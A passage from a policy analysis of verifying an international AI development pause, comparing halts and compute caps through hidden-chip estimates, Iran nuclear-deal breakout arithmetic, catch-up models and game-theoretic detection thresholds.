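| 100,000 | The remark about Plan A and a shutdown | 0.1% | 3% |
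| 500,000 | The scenario's covert project | 0.5% | 7% |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for smuggling through 2025 | 0.66% | 8% |
| 1.5 million | The AI Futures Project's median, before detection | 1.5% | 12% |
| 2.8 million | The top of the AI Futures Project's range | 2.8% | 17% |

The largest number of chips is 28 times the smallest, but the speeds differ only about fivefold. So if the square-root rule is roughly right, disagreement about how much a state could hide matters less than it first appears.

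The scenario provides one rough check on the rule. A reader asked why the covert project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when a racing industry could have made the same progress in about a year from 2030. The group replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. At 7 per cent of full speed, a year's work takes 14 years, which matches the scenario well. With a power of 0.7, it would take about 40 years. The match may be partly luck, because the scenario's project also learns from published research and its speed changes as its models improve.

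The table probably understates the hidden project's relative speed in one respect. Full speed in the table means the speed of the whole industry working as one. But companies duplicate each other's experiments, and the frontier moves at about the pace of the leading company. If that company had, for illustration, a fifth of the research compute, 500,000 hidden chips would equal 2.5 per cent of its compute and give the hidden project 16 per cent of the company's speed.

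### What a halt takes away from the cheater

A strict halt leaves a cheater with fewer chips to divert. If governments stop the production of AI chips, nobody can add to a hidden stockpile, and existing chips wear out. A reader who argued for dismantling the supply chain believed that most chips break after about five years of use, but this was an impression, and reliable figures are hard to find. If, for illustration, a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year, about a third are left after five years. The project would still move at 57 per cent of its original speed, assuming that speed varies with the square root of the number of chips.

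Chip scarcity alone would have to be extreme to cancel the larger gain from cheating under a halt. In the first example, a covert project gained 10 percentage points of full speed under a halt, while the same amount of extra compute gained 1.5 under the one-tenth cap. To erase that difference, the halt would have to cut the number of hidden chips by a factor of about 40. It might do so if most of the world's chips were destroyed before anyone could hide them, but not if the chips were left in place.

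The halt may matter more because it deprives the cheater of research to copy. Under Plan A, companies publish nearly everything they discover, and a covert project can read it. The AI Futures Project gives this as a main reason for letting compute grow while holding algorithms back, because a covert project can use published algorithms but not the new legal chips. If published research made training ten times more efficient over several years, 500,000 hidden chips could do what would once have taken 5 million. The legal companies would have the same algorithms and so keep their lead, but that lead would stop growing as soon as the agreement paused them. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, so a covert project would have to make most of these discoveries itself.

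A halt on large training runs that still allowed research on algorithms would therefore be unfortunate, because the legal frontier would stop advancing while the hidden project kept using other people's ideas. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant considered an extreme case in which researchers find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence needs few chips. If both governments know about it, each could secretly run superintelligent models on too few chips for the other to notice they were missing. The number of hidden chips would then hardly matter under either kind of agreement.

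### Small excesses that add up

Under a cap, slightly exceeding the limit in declared data centres may be a better way to cheat than hiding chips. The extra compute can be pooled with the rest, so it contributes to the country's most advanced models. A party that exceeds the one-tenth cap by 10 per cent uses an extra 0.01 of the pre-deal compute, the same amount as the hidden chips in the example, and moves about 5 per cent faster than the agreement permits. After ten years it is ahead by about half a year of permitted progress, a lead few governments would consider worth a confrontation.

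The result is different if nobody objects and each excess becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the party exceeds the limit by 10 per cent in the first year and then increases its compute by 10 per cent each year. By the tenth year it is using 2.6 times the permitted compute, and over the decade it has gained about three years of permitted progress. Since permitted progress runs at about a third of full speed, that equals one year at full speed. The covert project with 1 per cent of pre-deal compute gains exactly as much on a halted rival in the same time.

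The rival might see no sign of the covert project for ten years, but it would have ten chances to respond to the growing excess by complaining or raising its own use to match. If it matches the excess, neither side gains a lead, but the cap no longer limits either of them.

### What a lead over a halted rival is worth

A covert project can overtake a halted rival and still lose the race. In Gan's example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months. The follower starts cheating on the first day and overtakes the leader during the pause. The leader resumes on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower had made most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and once it was ahead it had only its own slower research. Gan therefore assumes that a government can benefit from a temporary lead before either side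 reaches that milestone. Without this assumption, the follower gains nothing decisive by breaking out. Under a halt with no date for resuming, the follower would have longer to extend its lead and to use it.

What a government can do with a better model also depends on the chips, robots and weapons already available to it. For this reason, the reader who favoured dismantling the chip supply chain thought Plan A was more vulnerable to a covert project. Under Plan A, a cheater could connect its secret model to a large stock of legal compute, an economy full of robots and an existing drone army. In a world with few chips and robots, it would first have to build factories and weapons, probably where its rivals could see them. The reader made an exception for a superintelligence that could produce an unbeatable force in a basement.

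This argument weakens the case that a halt makes cheating more rewarding, because a large lead in capability might bring little power. But it applies mainly to agreements that remove hardware. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so data centres full of chips would still be available to run a stolen or secretly trained model.

### Whether secret superintelligence is a prize at all

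All of this assumes that the cheater would survive if it succeeded, which Scher and colleagues doubt. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain expected that, in a world willing to do that or to adopt Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would both be too afraid of AI to attempt a covert project. On this view, the size of the lead doesn't matter, because the cheating payoff T is negative or close to zero.

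Gan's payoffs show how much fear this requires. In the illustrative version, surviving is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two otherwise split evenly. Compliance carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a secret advance by one side 20 per cent. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The two payoffs are then

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

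T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Cheating is worthwhile for the cheater, even though it doubles the risk of catastrophe. It stops being worthwhile when the risk from a secret advance exceeds 34 per cent, which is near the 40 per cent threshold in the simpler example given earlier.

The threshold depends heavily on the value of control. If control is worth 2 instead of 4, both payoffs are 1.6, and the temptation disappears even at a risk of 20 per cent. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence on which to base these values. A government that would be satisfied with security and a share of the benefits is much easier to deter than one that wants to dominate, but outsiders can only infer which kind they face.

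Another participant in the discussion objected that fear determines what limit countries agree on but does not make them respect it. Each country can gain power over the other by building AI somewhat stronger than would be best for both. Governments that consider AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The cheater would be seeking a model somewhat better than the rival's, rather than superintelligence, and may consider that model safe enough to control.

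The objection rests on simple economics. Two countries choosing the limit that is best for both would set it where the benefit of slightly more capability just balances the extra risk. A very small step past that limit therefore does almost no net harm, and the harm grows with the size of the step. The joint decision leaves out power gained over the rival, because one side's gain is the other's loss, but a country acting alone counts it.

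Suppose a violator takes a step of size x, which brings 10x in power and 5x² in added losses from danger. The net gain is largest at x = 1, where it is 5. If AI is ten times as dangerous, the losses are 50x², and the net gain is largest at x = 0.1, where it is 0.5. The greater danger makes the best violation smaller, but a small violation is still better for the violator than none.

The participant's claim that countries "can always" gain in this way is too strong, because a government that cheats also needs a hidden site and risks staff talking and the consequences of discovery. If these drawbacks lower the payoff from cheating by 1 in the example, the first government still cheats and the second doesn't. A sudden rise in danger just past the limit would also deter cheating, since even a small first step would then be very dangerous. A government that is afraid enough may find the remaining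 temptation too small to act on.

How much a government must fear a dangerous technology to refrain from using it depends on what it believes about its rival. The participant who raised the case of the very efficient algorithm pointed out that a government needs more conviction to refrain alone than to sign a mutual agreement. A signatory gets its rival's restraint in return for its own, but a government that refrains while it suspects its rival of cheating gets nothing in return, and has to believe that using the technology would be worse than letting the rival have it first.

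## Estimating how long a breakout takes

Whether a government can respond to a violation in time depends on how long the cheater's breakout takes. Analysts learned to estimate breakout time for Iran's nuclear programme, where they understood the physics and had years of inspection data. Estimates of AI breakout time rely on similar reasoning but almost no data.

### The arithmetic of the Iran deal

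In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators judged the limits largely by how far they lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb.

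Uranium-235 is the isotope a bomb needs. It makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium but about 90 per cent of the uranium in a typical weapon. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas, a process called enrichment, and analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation is then a simple division:

breakout time = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU each performs per year)

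Shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, estimated how quickly Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges at up to 1 SWU a year each, so it would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. Iran also had tons of uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent, and starting from that would have halved the time.

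| First-generation centrifuges | Starting from natural uranium | Using the 3.5 per cent stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (all those installed) | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 9,000 (those running) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 (a limit under discussion) | About 9 months | 7 to 8 months, if only 500 kg remained |

The stockpile matters because most of the enrichment work comes early. About 7 in 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 20 per cent means removing about 965 of the other atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only 27 more. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called enriched uranium "stored enrichment work" in an essay quoted in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

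The deal therefore limited the machines, the stockpile and the enrichment level together. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, describes the limits. Iran had to cut its roughly 19,500 installed centrifuges to about 6,000, of which about 5,000 could enrich uranium for the next ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, down from nearly 12 tons. One bomb requires roughly 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, so Iran would have had to start partly from natural uranium. The official estimate of breakout time rose from two or three months to about twelve.

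The exact cap was 5,060 working centrifuges. On Heinonen's figures, breakout with these machines would take just under twelve months starting from natural uranium, and somewhat less using the permitted stockpile. But Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, puts each machine's actual output at about 0.8 SWU a year, which would lengthen the twelve months to nearly fifteen. Other analysts cited by FPRI calculated a breakout time of one year for 6,000 centrifuges and a 500-kilogram stockpile, while Heinonen got seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and the same stockpile. Expert estimates could therefore differ by several months even for well-understood machines.

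### What the twelve months left out

Besides enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, and build a device to detonate it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that these steps would take about a year, but that Iran could do them while enriching, so the total was still about a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says that a single untested bomb would have little military value. A government that wanted several would need more material and more time.

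The larger omission from the one-year estimate was secret sites. The estimate covered only Iran's declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use hidden ones. After American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, Iran Watch estimated how long a secret site would need to enrich uranium for five bombs. It assumed the site would have 3,132 advanced centrifuges, which would fit in an area about the size of two ice hockey rinks.

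| Starting material | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 992 days |
| Enriched to 5 per cent | 153 days | 305 days |
| Enriched to 60 per cent | 15 days | 29 days |

These times exclude building the site and installing the centrifuges. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time, but starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent instead of natural uranium divides it by more than thirty. A small hidden site is therefore dangerous mainly if its owner also has a stockpile of enriched uranium.

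Heinonen reasoned that detection and response must both fit within the breakout time. If Iran had broken the deal openly, he thought inspectors would have noticed within about two weeks. If it had tried to hide the violation, laboratory analysis of samples would have taken at least two months and a second round would have added another, leaving other governments only three or four months to act. He also warned of a "creep-out", in which Iran would exceed the limits a little at a time, and a "sneak-out" at secret facilities. These closely resemble the small excesses and covert training described earlier.

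The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By June 2020 estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, and by March 2022 to as little as a week. The physicist Rob Goldston calculates that raising Iran's entire 60 per cent stockpile to weapons grade would take about 1 per cent as much enrichment work as producing it did. Breakout time measures what a government could do. Iran's fell by a factor of about fifty, yet American intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

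Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports a ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June, and 60 days of nuclear talks that ended in August without a deal. In November Iran told the IAEA that discussions about monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

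Nobody can now calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but it cannot check. That would be enough for about 13 bombs on Iran Watch's figures. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also does not know where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The strikes probably lengthened the breakout time, but they also ended the inspections needed to estimate it.

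### How fast a follower catches a halted leader

The same division works for a training run, with compute in place of enrichment work and chips in place of centrifuges. A trained model resembles the enriched stockpile, because a government that has a strong model has already done much of the work. But AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, since nobody knows how much capability would give a government a decisive lead.

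Gan avoids that problem by asking a narrower question. Suppose a leader and a follower agree to stop, and the follower secretly carries on. The catch-up time, T*, is the number of months until the follower draws level with the halted leader. In the simplest version of the model, it depends on three quantities:

- G₀ is the gap in capability between the two countries when the leader stops.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research, meaning how much of the gap it closes each month by its own discoveries.
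- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published, leaked or copied ideas.

When the gap is G, the follower closes it at a speed of a + δG. Its own research adds the same amount every month, but diffusion adds less and less, because there is less left to copy. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

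T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. For example, if the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 points a month and δ is 0.132, then u is about 3.9 and T* is 12 months.

| Remaining gap | Closed per month by diffusion | Closed per month by own research | Months since the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
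| 100 | 13.2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 12.0 |

The follower closes half the gap in under four months but takes five to close the last quarter. At its initial speed of 16.6 points a month, it would have closed the whole gap in six months. Because it slows down, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for twelve months before the follower passes it. The more the follower depends on copying, the more extra time the leader has.

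Gan took the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and did not measure it. The project proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly twelve months to catch a halted leader, and Gan chose values that reproduce a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up. For the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's initial progress if the lag were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. Nobody has measured the true share, so the results below show how a window changes under stated assumptions and are not forecasts for China or the United States.

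### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

In Gan's main example, both countries keep building data centres during the pause. Compute doubles every six months and research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a secret programme could double the speed of its own research every year. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after one year of full compliance, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

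Doubling a in the simple formula gives 8.2 months, and doubling it again gives 5.1, so most of the decline comes from the follower's faster research. The visible gap in capability hasn't changed, because neither country has trained a better model. An inspector who compared only the two countries' models would think the agreement was stable, even though the time available to respond had fallen by more than half.

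A fixed inspection standard can therefore become too slow during the pause. Suppose the parties design a system that finds any violation within ten months, which is fast enough on the first day. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the inspectors take the full ten months, they find the violation more than a month after the follower has passed the leader. They would need to find it even earlier to give the leader time to restart its own research.

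Rivals that are closer to each other have less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and makes all its progress through its own research, it closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Because it wasn't copying, it has no bonus period when copying runs out. Two years into the pause, closing the lag takes 1.22 months, or about five weeks.

If the two countries have equal models, the catch-up time is zero, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Gan then asks how long a cheater would need to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country would have made in its first 12 months at full speed, building one takes 12 months at the start of the pause and less once compute has grown.

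| Rivals | Breakout at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81 per cent of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| Six months behind, 41 per cent from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.61 months | 2.60 months |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |
| Equal models and compute, 12 months' progress decisive | 12.0 months | 7.02 months | 3.86 months |

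The last row looks reassuring only because of how large a lead it assumes is decisive. If a lead of six months' progress were decisive, the window would start at six months and, after two years, fall to 1.71 months. Analysts of the Iran deal could at least agree on 25 kilograms as the threshold. Analysts of an AI agreement have to choose what lead counts as decisive, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

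Gan's follower is a whole national programme, so these times fit an open dash or large-scale cheating in declared data centres. A covert project would probably take longer, unless it starts with a copy of the leader's model.

### The overhang under a cap that lets compute grow

Davidson, of Forethought, quantifies his "dry tinder" objection to Plan A. He measures the time from the start of an intelligence explosion to superintelligence, which is a different interval from Gan's.

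Under Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and more slowly afterwards. Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. At the AI Futures Project's rate, each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times faster, so it would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

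The 2040 figure is a large extrapolation. It assumes that the same fivefold gain holds through four successive tenfold increases, although some experiments take a certain amount of time no matter how many chips are available. With a square-root rule instead, the explosion would be 10 times faster in 2033, lasting about five weeks, and 100 times faster in 2040, lasting about four days. Kokotajlo's own guess that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away in 2033 implies a 12-fold speedup. These estimates differ a lot, but under all of them, inspectors who take two months to confirm a violation would be too late.

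The overhang includes algorithms as well as compute. Because companies under Plan A publish their research, a violator would know the algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous, and could switch to them almost at once. These algorithms would be the closest AI equivalent of Iran's 60 per cent uranium, since somebody has already done the slow work and a cheater only has to finish it.

Davidson thinks the short breakout time would also make the pause less stable. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence within weeks has a reason to move first, much as Schelling expected of disarmed nuclear powers in a crisis. More countries and companies would become able to attempt a breakout as the 2030s went on. Plan A would also narrow the gap between the United States and China. By Davidson's account, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before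 the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20, and both have access to the same published algorithms. In Gan's model, greater equality of this kind shortens the window further.

Davidson would instead ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. An open dash would then take longer, and governments could change course more easily. If software turned out to be the riskier path, they could start building data centres again, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy data centres that had become enormously valuable.

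The drawback is that software leaks to covert projects, which led the AI Futures Project to hold algorithms back. Davidson suggests better information security and favouring algorithms that work well only on a very large scale. Companies could also design their software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. None of these measures would stop leaks completely. Davidson also worries that models that gain ability from better software may be harder to make safe than models that gain it from more compute, because the latter can reason in text that people can read. He leans towards starting with software but is not sure.

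The choice between the two caps depends on which kind of breakout is the greater threat. More compute mainly shortens an open breakout, whereas better software also speeds up a covert one. If inspectors can find nearly every hidden chip, Davidson's cap gives governments more time. If they are likely to miss hundreds of thousands of chips, Plan A's restrictions on software become more attractive.

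### Three kinds of halt compared with a cap

Breakout time under a training halt depends on whether the supply of chips keeps growing. If factories keep producing them, the time shrinks throughout the pause, as in Gan's main example. If governments freeze the total stock, a secret programme launched in the third year has no more chips than one launched on the first day. Setting compute growth to zero in Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, whenever the breakout starts. The main example gives only 12 months at the start of the pause, because the cheater keeps gaining chips during the breakout.

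Removing chips lengthens the time further. If the follower kept 1 per cent of its chips, its own research would run at a tenth of the previous speed, and the same equations give a catch-up time of about 35 months. This hundredfold cut only slightly more than doubles the time because Gan assumes that diffusion does not depend on compute, so the follower would still copy the leader's ideas as fast as before. In practice, unless it stole the finished model, a country would need a large training run to turn those ideas into a comparable model, and with so few chips this could take many years.

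Dismantling must include the chip factories. Davidson points out that a government could otherwise quickly replace its lost data centres, and that in an economy full of robots it could soon rebuild the factories too. Today, building an advanced chip factory takes years, and that delay would probably add more to breakout time than anything in Gan's formula.

A cap can use the same hardware rules as a halt, but it lets the honest side keep making progress. Suppose the leader in the earlier illustration slows from 16.6 points a month to 10 while the follower secretly continues at full effort. The leader still progresses faster than the follower does through its own research, so it keeps its lead, but the gap settles at about 50 points. If the leader later had to stop, the follower would pass it in 8 months instead of 12. So a slow cap can prevent a breakout from succeeding but still reduce how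 long the leader would stay ahead if it later stopped.

| Agreement | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|
| Halt, chip production continues | Falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years in Gan's example |
| Halt, chip stock frozen | About 15 months, and constant if algorithms stand still |
| Halt, chips and factories dismantled | About 35 months with 1 per cent of chips left; probably years longer if the cheater has to rebuild |
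| Cap, compute grows and software is held back | An explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks by 2033 on Davidson's figures |
| Cap, hardware frozen and software advances | Longer at first for an open dash; shrinks as algorithms improve and leak |

Gan's estimate in months and Davidson's in weeks shouldn't be compared directly, because passing a halted rival is a much smaller achievement than reaching superintelligence. The direction of change within each row is more reliable than the numbers. A halt that lets chip production continue has the same weakness as Plan A, so a halt meant to gain time needs limits on chips as well as on training.

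### Why a fixed threshold wears down

Freezing the number of chips keeps breakout time constant only if each chip stays equally useful. Iran's centrifuges improved. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a second-generation machine could match the first generation's output in about a fifth of the space, so a secret plant could be much smaller. Limiting the number of better machines also could not remove the experience Iran had gained with them. When American officials considered restoring the 2015 deal, they expected a breakout time of less than a year even if Iran returned to compliance.

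AI thresholds have the same problem, and it probably develops faster. Better algorithms loosen any fixed limit, as described earlier, and better chips fit the same compute into smaller buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection changes as sites shrink. The table shows its findings alongside how much training each site could do in 100 days, at the conversion rate used earlier.

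| Site, in H100-equivalents | Compute in 100 days | Limits proposed at this level | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | Two proposals | A very large facility, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | None of the four | About 10 megawatts of power and large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | One proposal | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
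| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | The MIRI draft | Equipment that fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. That figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a government is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even the existence of one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

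At the illustrative rate used earlier, with algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need a tenth of that in about two years and a hundredth in about four. A hidden site able to train it in 100 days would shrink from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000 and then to 1,000. If the threshold stayed at 10^27 FLOP, the dangerous model would become legal. Lowering it to 10^25 would keep the model illegal, but inspectors would then have to find sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings, such as supermarkets.

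Koopmanschap and Barten find that other parts of enforcement are less affected by falling compute requirements. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whatever the threshold is, and they can track new chips from the few factories that make them. Falling requirements mainly increase the danger from chips that were already missing when the agreement began. This is one reason for the MIRI draft to require nearly all chips to be moved into declared facilities at the start, and to restrict research. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is already far too low to enforce by satellite.

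A cheater can also use the erosion to shorten the violation by waiting. Suppose a forbidden model needs 10^28 FLOP today, a government has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. A run started today would take 1,000 days. If the government waits a year, the run takes 333 days and finishes on day 698, about ten months earlier. If it waits two years, the run takes 111 days and finishes on day 841, still earlier than if it had started today. The chips have to stay hidden throughout, but the staff, power use and network traffic that might reveal a training run would last less than four months instead of almost three years.

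## Calculating the detection probability that deters cheating

A government considering cheating must weigh the potential gain against the chance that its rival detects the cheating in time to respond. If that chance is high enough, cheating is no better than complying. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the game theory of inspections, defines deterrence this way, and its model requires detection within a critical time.

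### The break-even condition

Let q be the probability that the other side detects a violation within the response window and answers it. (Earlier, q stood for the risk of catastrophe. From here on it means detection.) A cheater whom nobody stops gets T, and one whose rival responds in time gets the race payoff R. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − q)T + qR

A party that complies gets C, assuming its rival complies too. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

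C ≥ (1 − q)T + qR

Moving the terms with q to one side gives q(T − R) ≥ T − C, and dividing by T − R gives

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The right-hand side is the required detection probability. Its numerator is what a party gains by cheating undetected. Its denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating undetected and the payoff from provoking a race.

The required detection probability rises with T, because a larger gain from cheating justifies a larger risk of being caught. It falls with C, because a party that does well under the agreement has more to lose. It rises with R, because a cheater who finds a race tolerable has less to fear from discovery. This last effect is a problem for negotiators, because anything that makes an agreement's collapse less painful also increases the incentive to cheat.

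Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the required detection probability. An assessor therefore only has to judge where C lies between R and T. They could do this by asking an official to imagine a gamble that leads either to a successful breakout or to an open race, and to say how likely the race would have to be before they preferred to keep the agreement. That likelihood is the required detection probability.

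### Survival, control and cost

Gan's payoffs show what goes into each term. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the country then holds (1 for surviving, plus its share of control, which is worth 4 in total), minus what the country spent.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
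| It cheats and nobody answers (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It complies while the rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The required probability is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. A system that misses two violations in three would therefore deter a government with these payoffs.

The temptation to cheat, T − C, is only 0.7 because larger numbers partly cancel. Sole control adds 1.6 after accounting for the risk of catastrophe, while the extra danger subtracts 0.3 and the extra cost subtracts 0.6. Small errors in the inputs can therefore change the required detection probability a good deal. Raising T by 0.1 moves it to 35 per cent, and raising R by 0.1 moves it to 33 per cent. Raising C by 0.1 has the largest effect, lowering it to 27 per cent.

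The value of control again has a large effect. The table below changes that value and keeps everything else the same.

| Value of sole control | C | T | R | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 4 (Gan's value) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 6 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 50% |

With these risks, the detection probability needed to deter cheating never exceeds 70 per cent, however much a government wants control, because the agreement still gives it half the control with less danger than a race.

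The danger of AI lowers the required detection probability far more if the agreement reduces that danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when rivals would deploy artificial general intelligence, and finds that a risk of catastrophe that enters every player's payoffs cancels out and deters nobody. With Gan's payoffs, a shared risk has a small effect. The required probability is 70 per cent with no danger and 62.5 per cent with a 20 per cent risk in every outcome. Gan's unequal risks lower it to 32 per cent, because complying is then safer than cheating or racing. An assessor therefore has to know whether a government believes that keeping the agreement makes it safer, as well as whether it fears AI.

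The detection probability needed to deter cheating can differ between the two parties. Suppose the leading country would get 60 per cent of the control in a race and keeps that share under the agreement. Its required probability falls to 17 per cent, but the follower's rises to 43 per cent, because the follower gets less from complying while the prize for breaking out alone is unchanged. Inspectors have to meet the higher figure to deter both.

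An agreement can also be written to raise C. Gan considers a pause in which both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk under compliance raises C to 2.6 and lowers the required detection probability to 27 per cent. Aarne and Petrie, whose model appears below, suggest that a country that is behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leading country.

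### A halt and a cap on the same scale

A stricter agreement changes both T and C. A halt tends to raise T, because a hidden project gains more on a rival that has stopped. It could raise or lower C. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, and R is 1.0 throughout.

| Agreement | C | T | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 2.5 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Halt, with compliance worth the same | 2.5 | 4.0 | 50% |
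| Halt, with compliance worth more | 3.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| Halt, with compliance worth less | 2.0 | 4.0 | 67% |

If the halt raises only the payoff from cheating, it needs twice the detection probability of the cap. If it also raises C by 0.5, the extra detection probability it needs falls by about two thirds. To need no more detection than the cap, the halt must increase C − R in the same proportion as T − R. Here T − R grows by half, from 2.0 to 3.0, so C − R must also grow by half, which raises C to 3.25.

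Whether a halt raises C depends on how much a government values the halt. A government that shares MIRI's fears would value it far above a cap that lets models keep improving. Another government might care more about the medicines and economic growth that better models could bring, and for that government the last row is the realistic case.

R may also change. A race that follows years of data-centre construction could be faster and more dangerous than one today. If that lowers R to 0.5 under the cap, a detection probability of only 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating. A race that follows the collapse of a halt might be slower and safer if the halt has removed many of the chips. Raising R to 1.5 in the third row increases the required probability from 33 to 40 per cent.

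The comparison therefore requires estimates of both how much a halt adds to the cheater's prize and how much the halt is worth to a party that keeps it. In a close case, the result can depend on R.

### The odds of winning a race

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether an agreement would be stable if it relied on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how each chip has been used. They base their analysis on the odds of winning.

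They set the value of the agreement at 1 and use three other quantities. U(W) is the value of winning the AI race, P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that a party wins if it is the first to defect. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Defection doesn't pay when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so P(W|D) must stay below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, to deter cheating. A government would break the agreement only if its odds of winning were better than about three to one.

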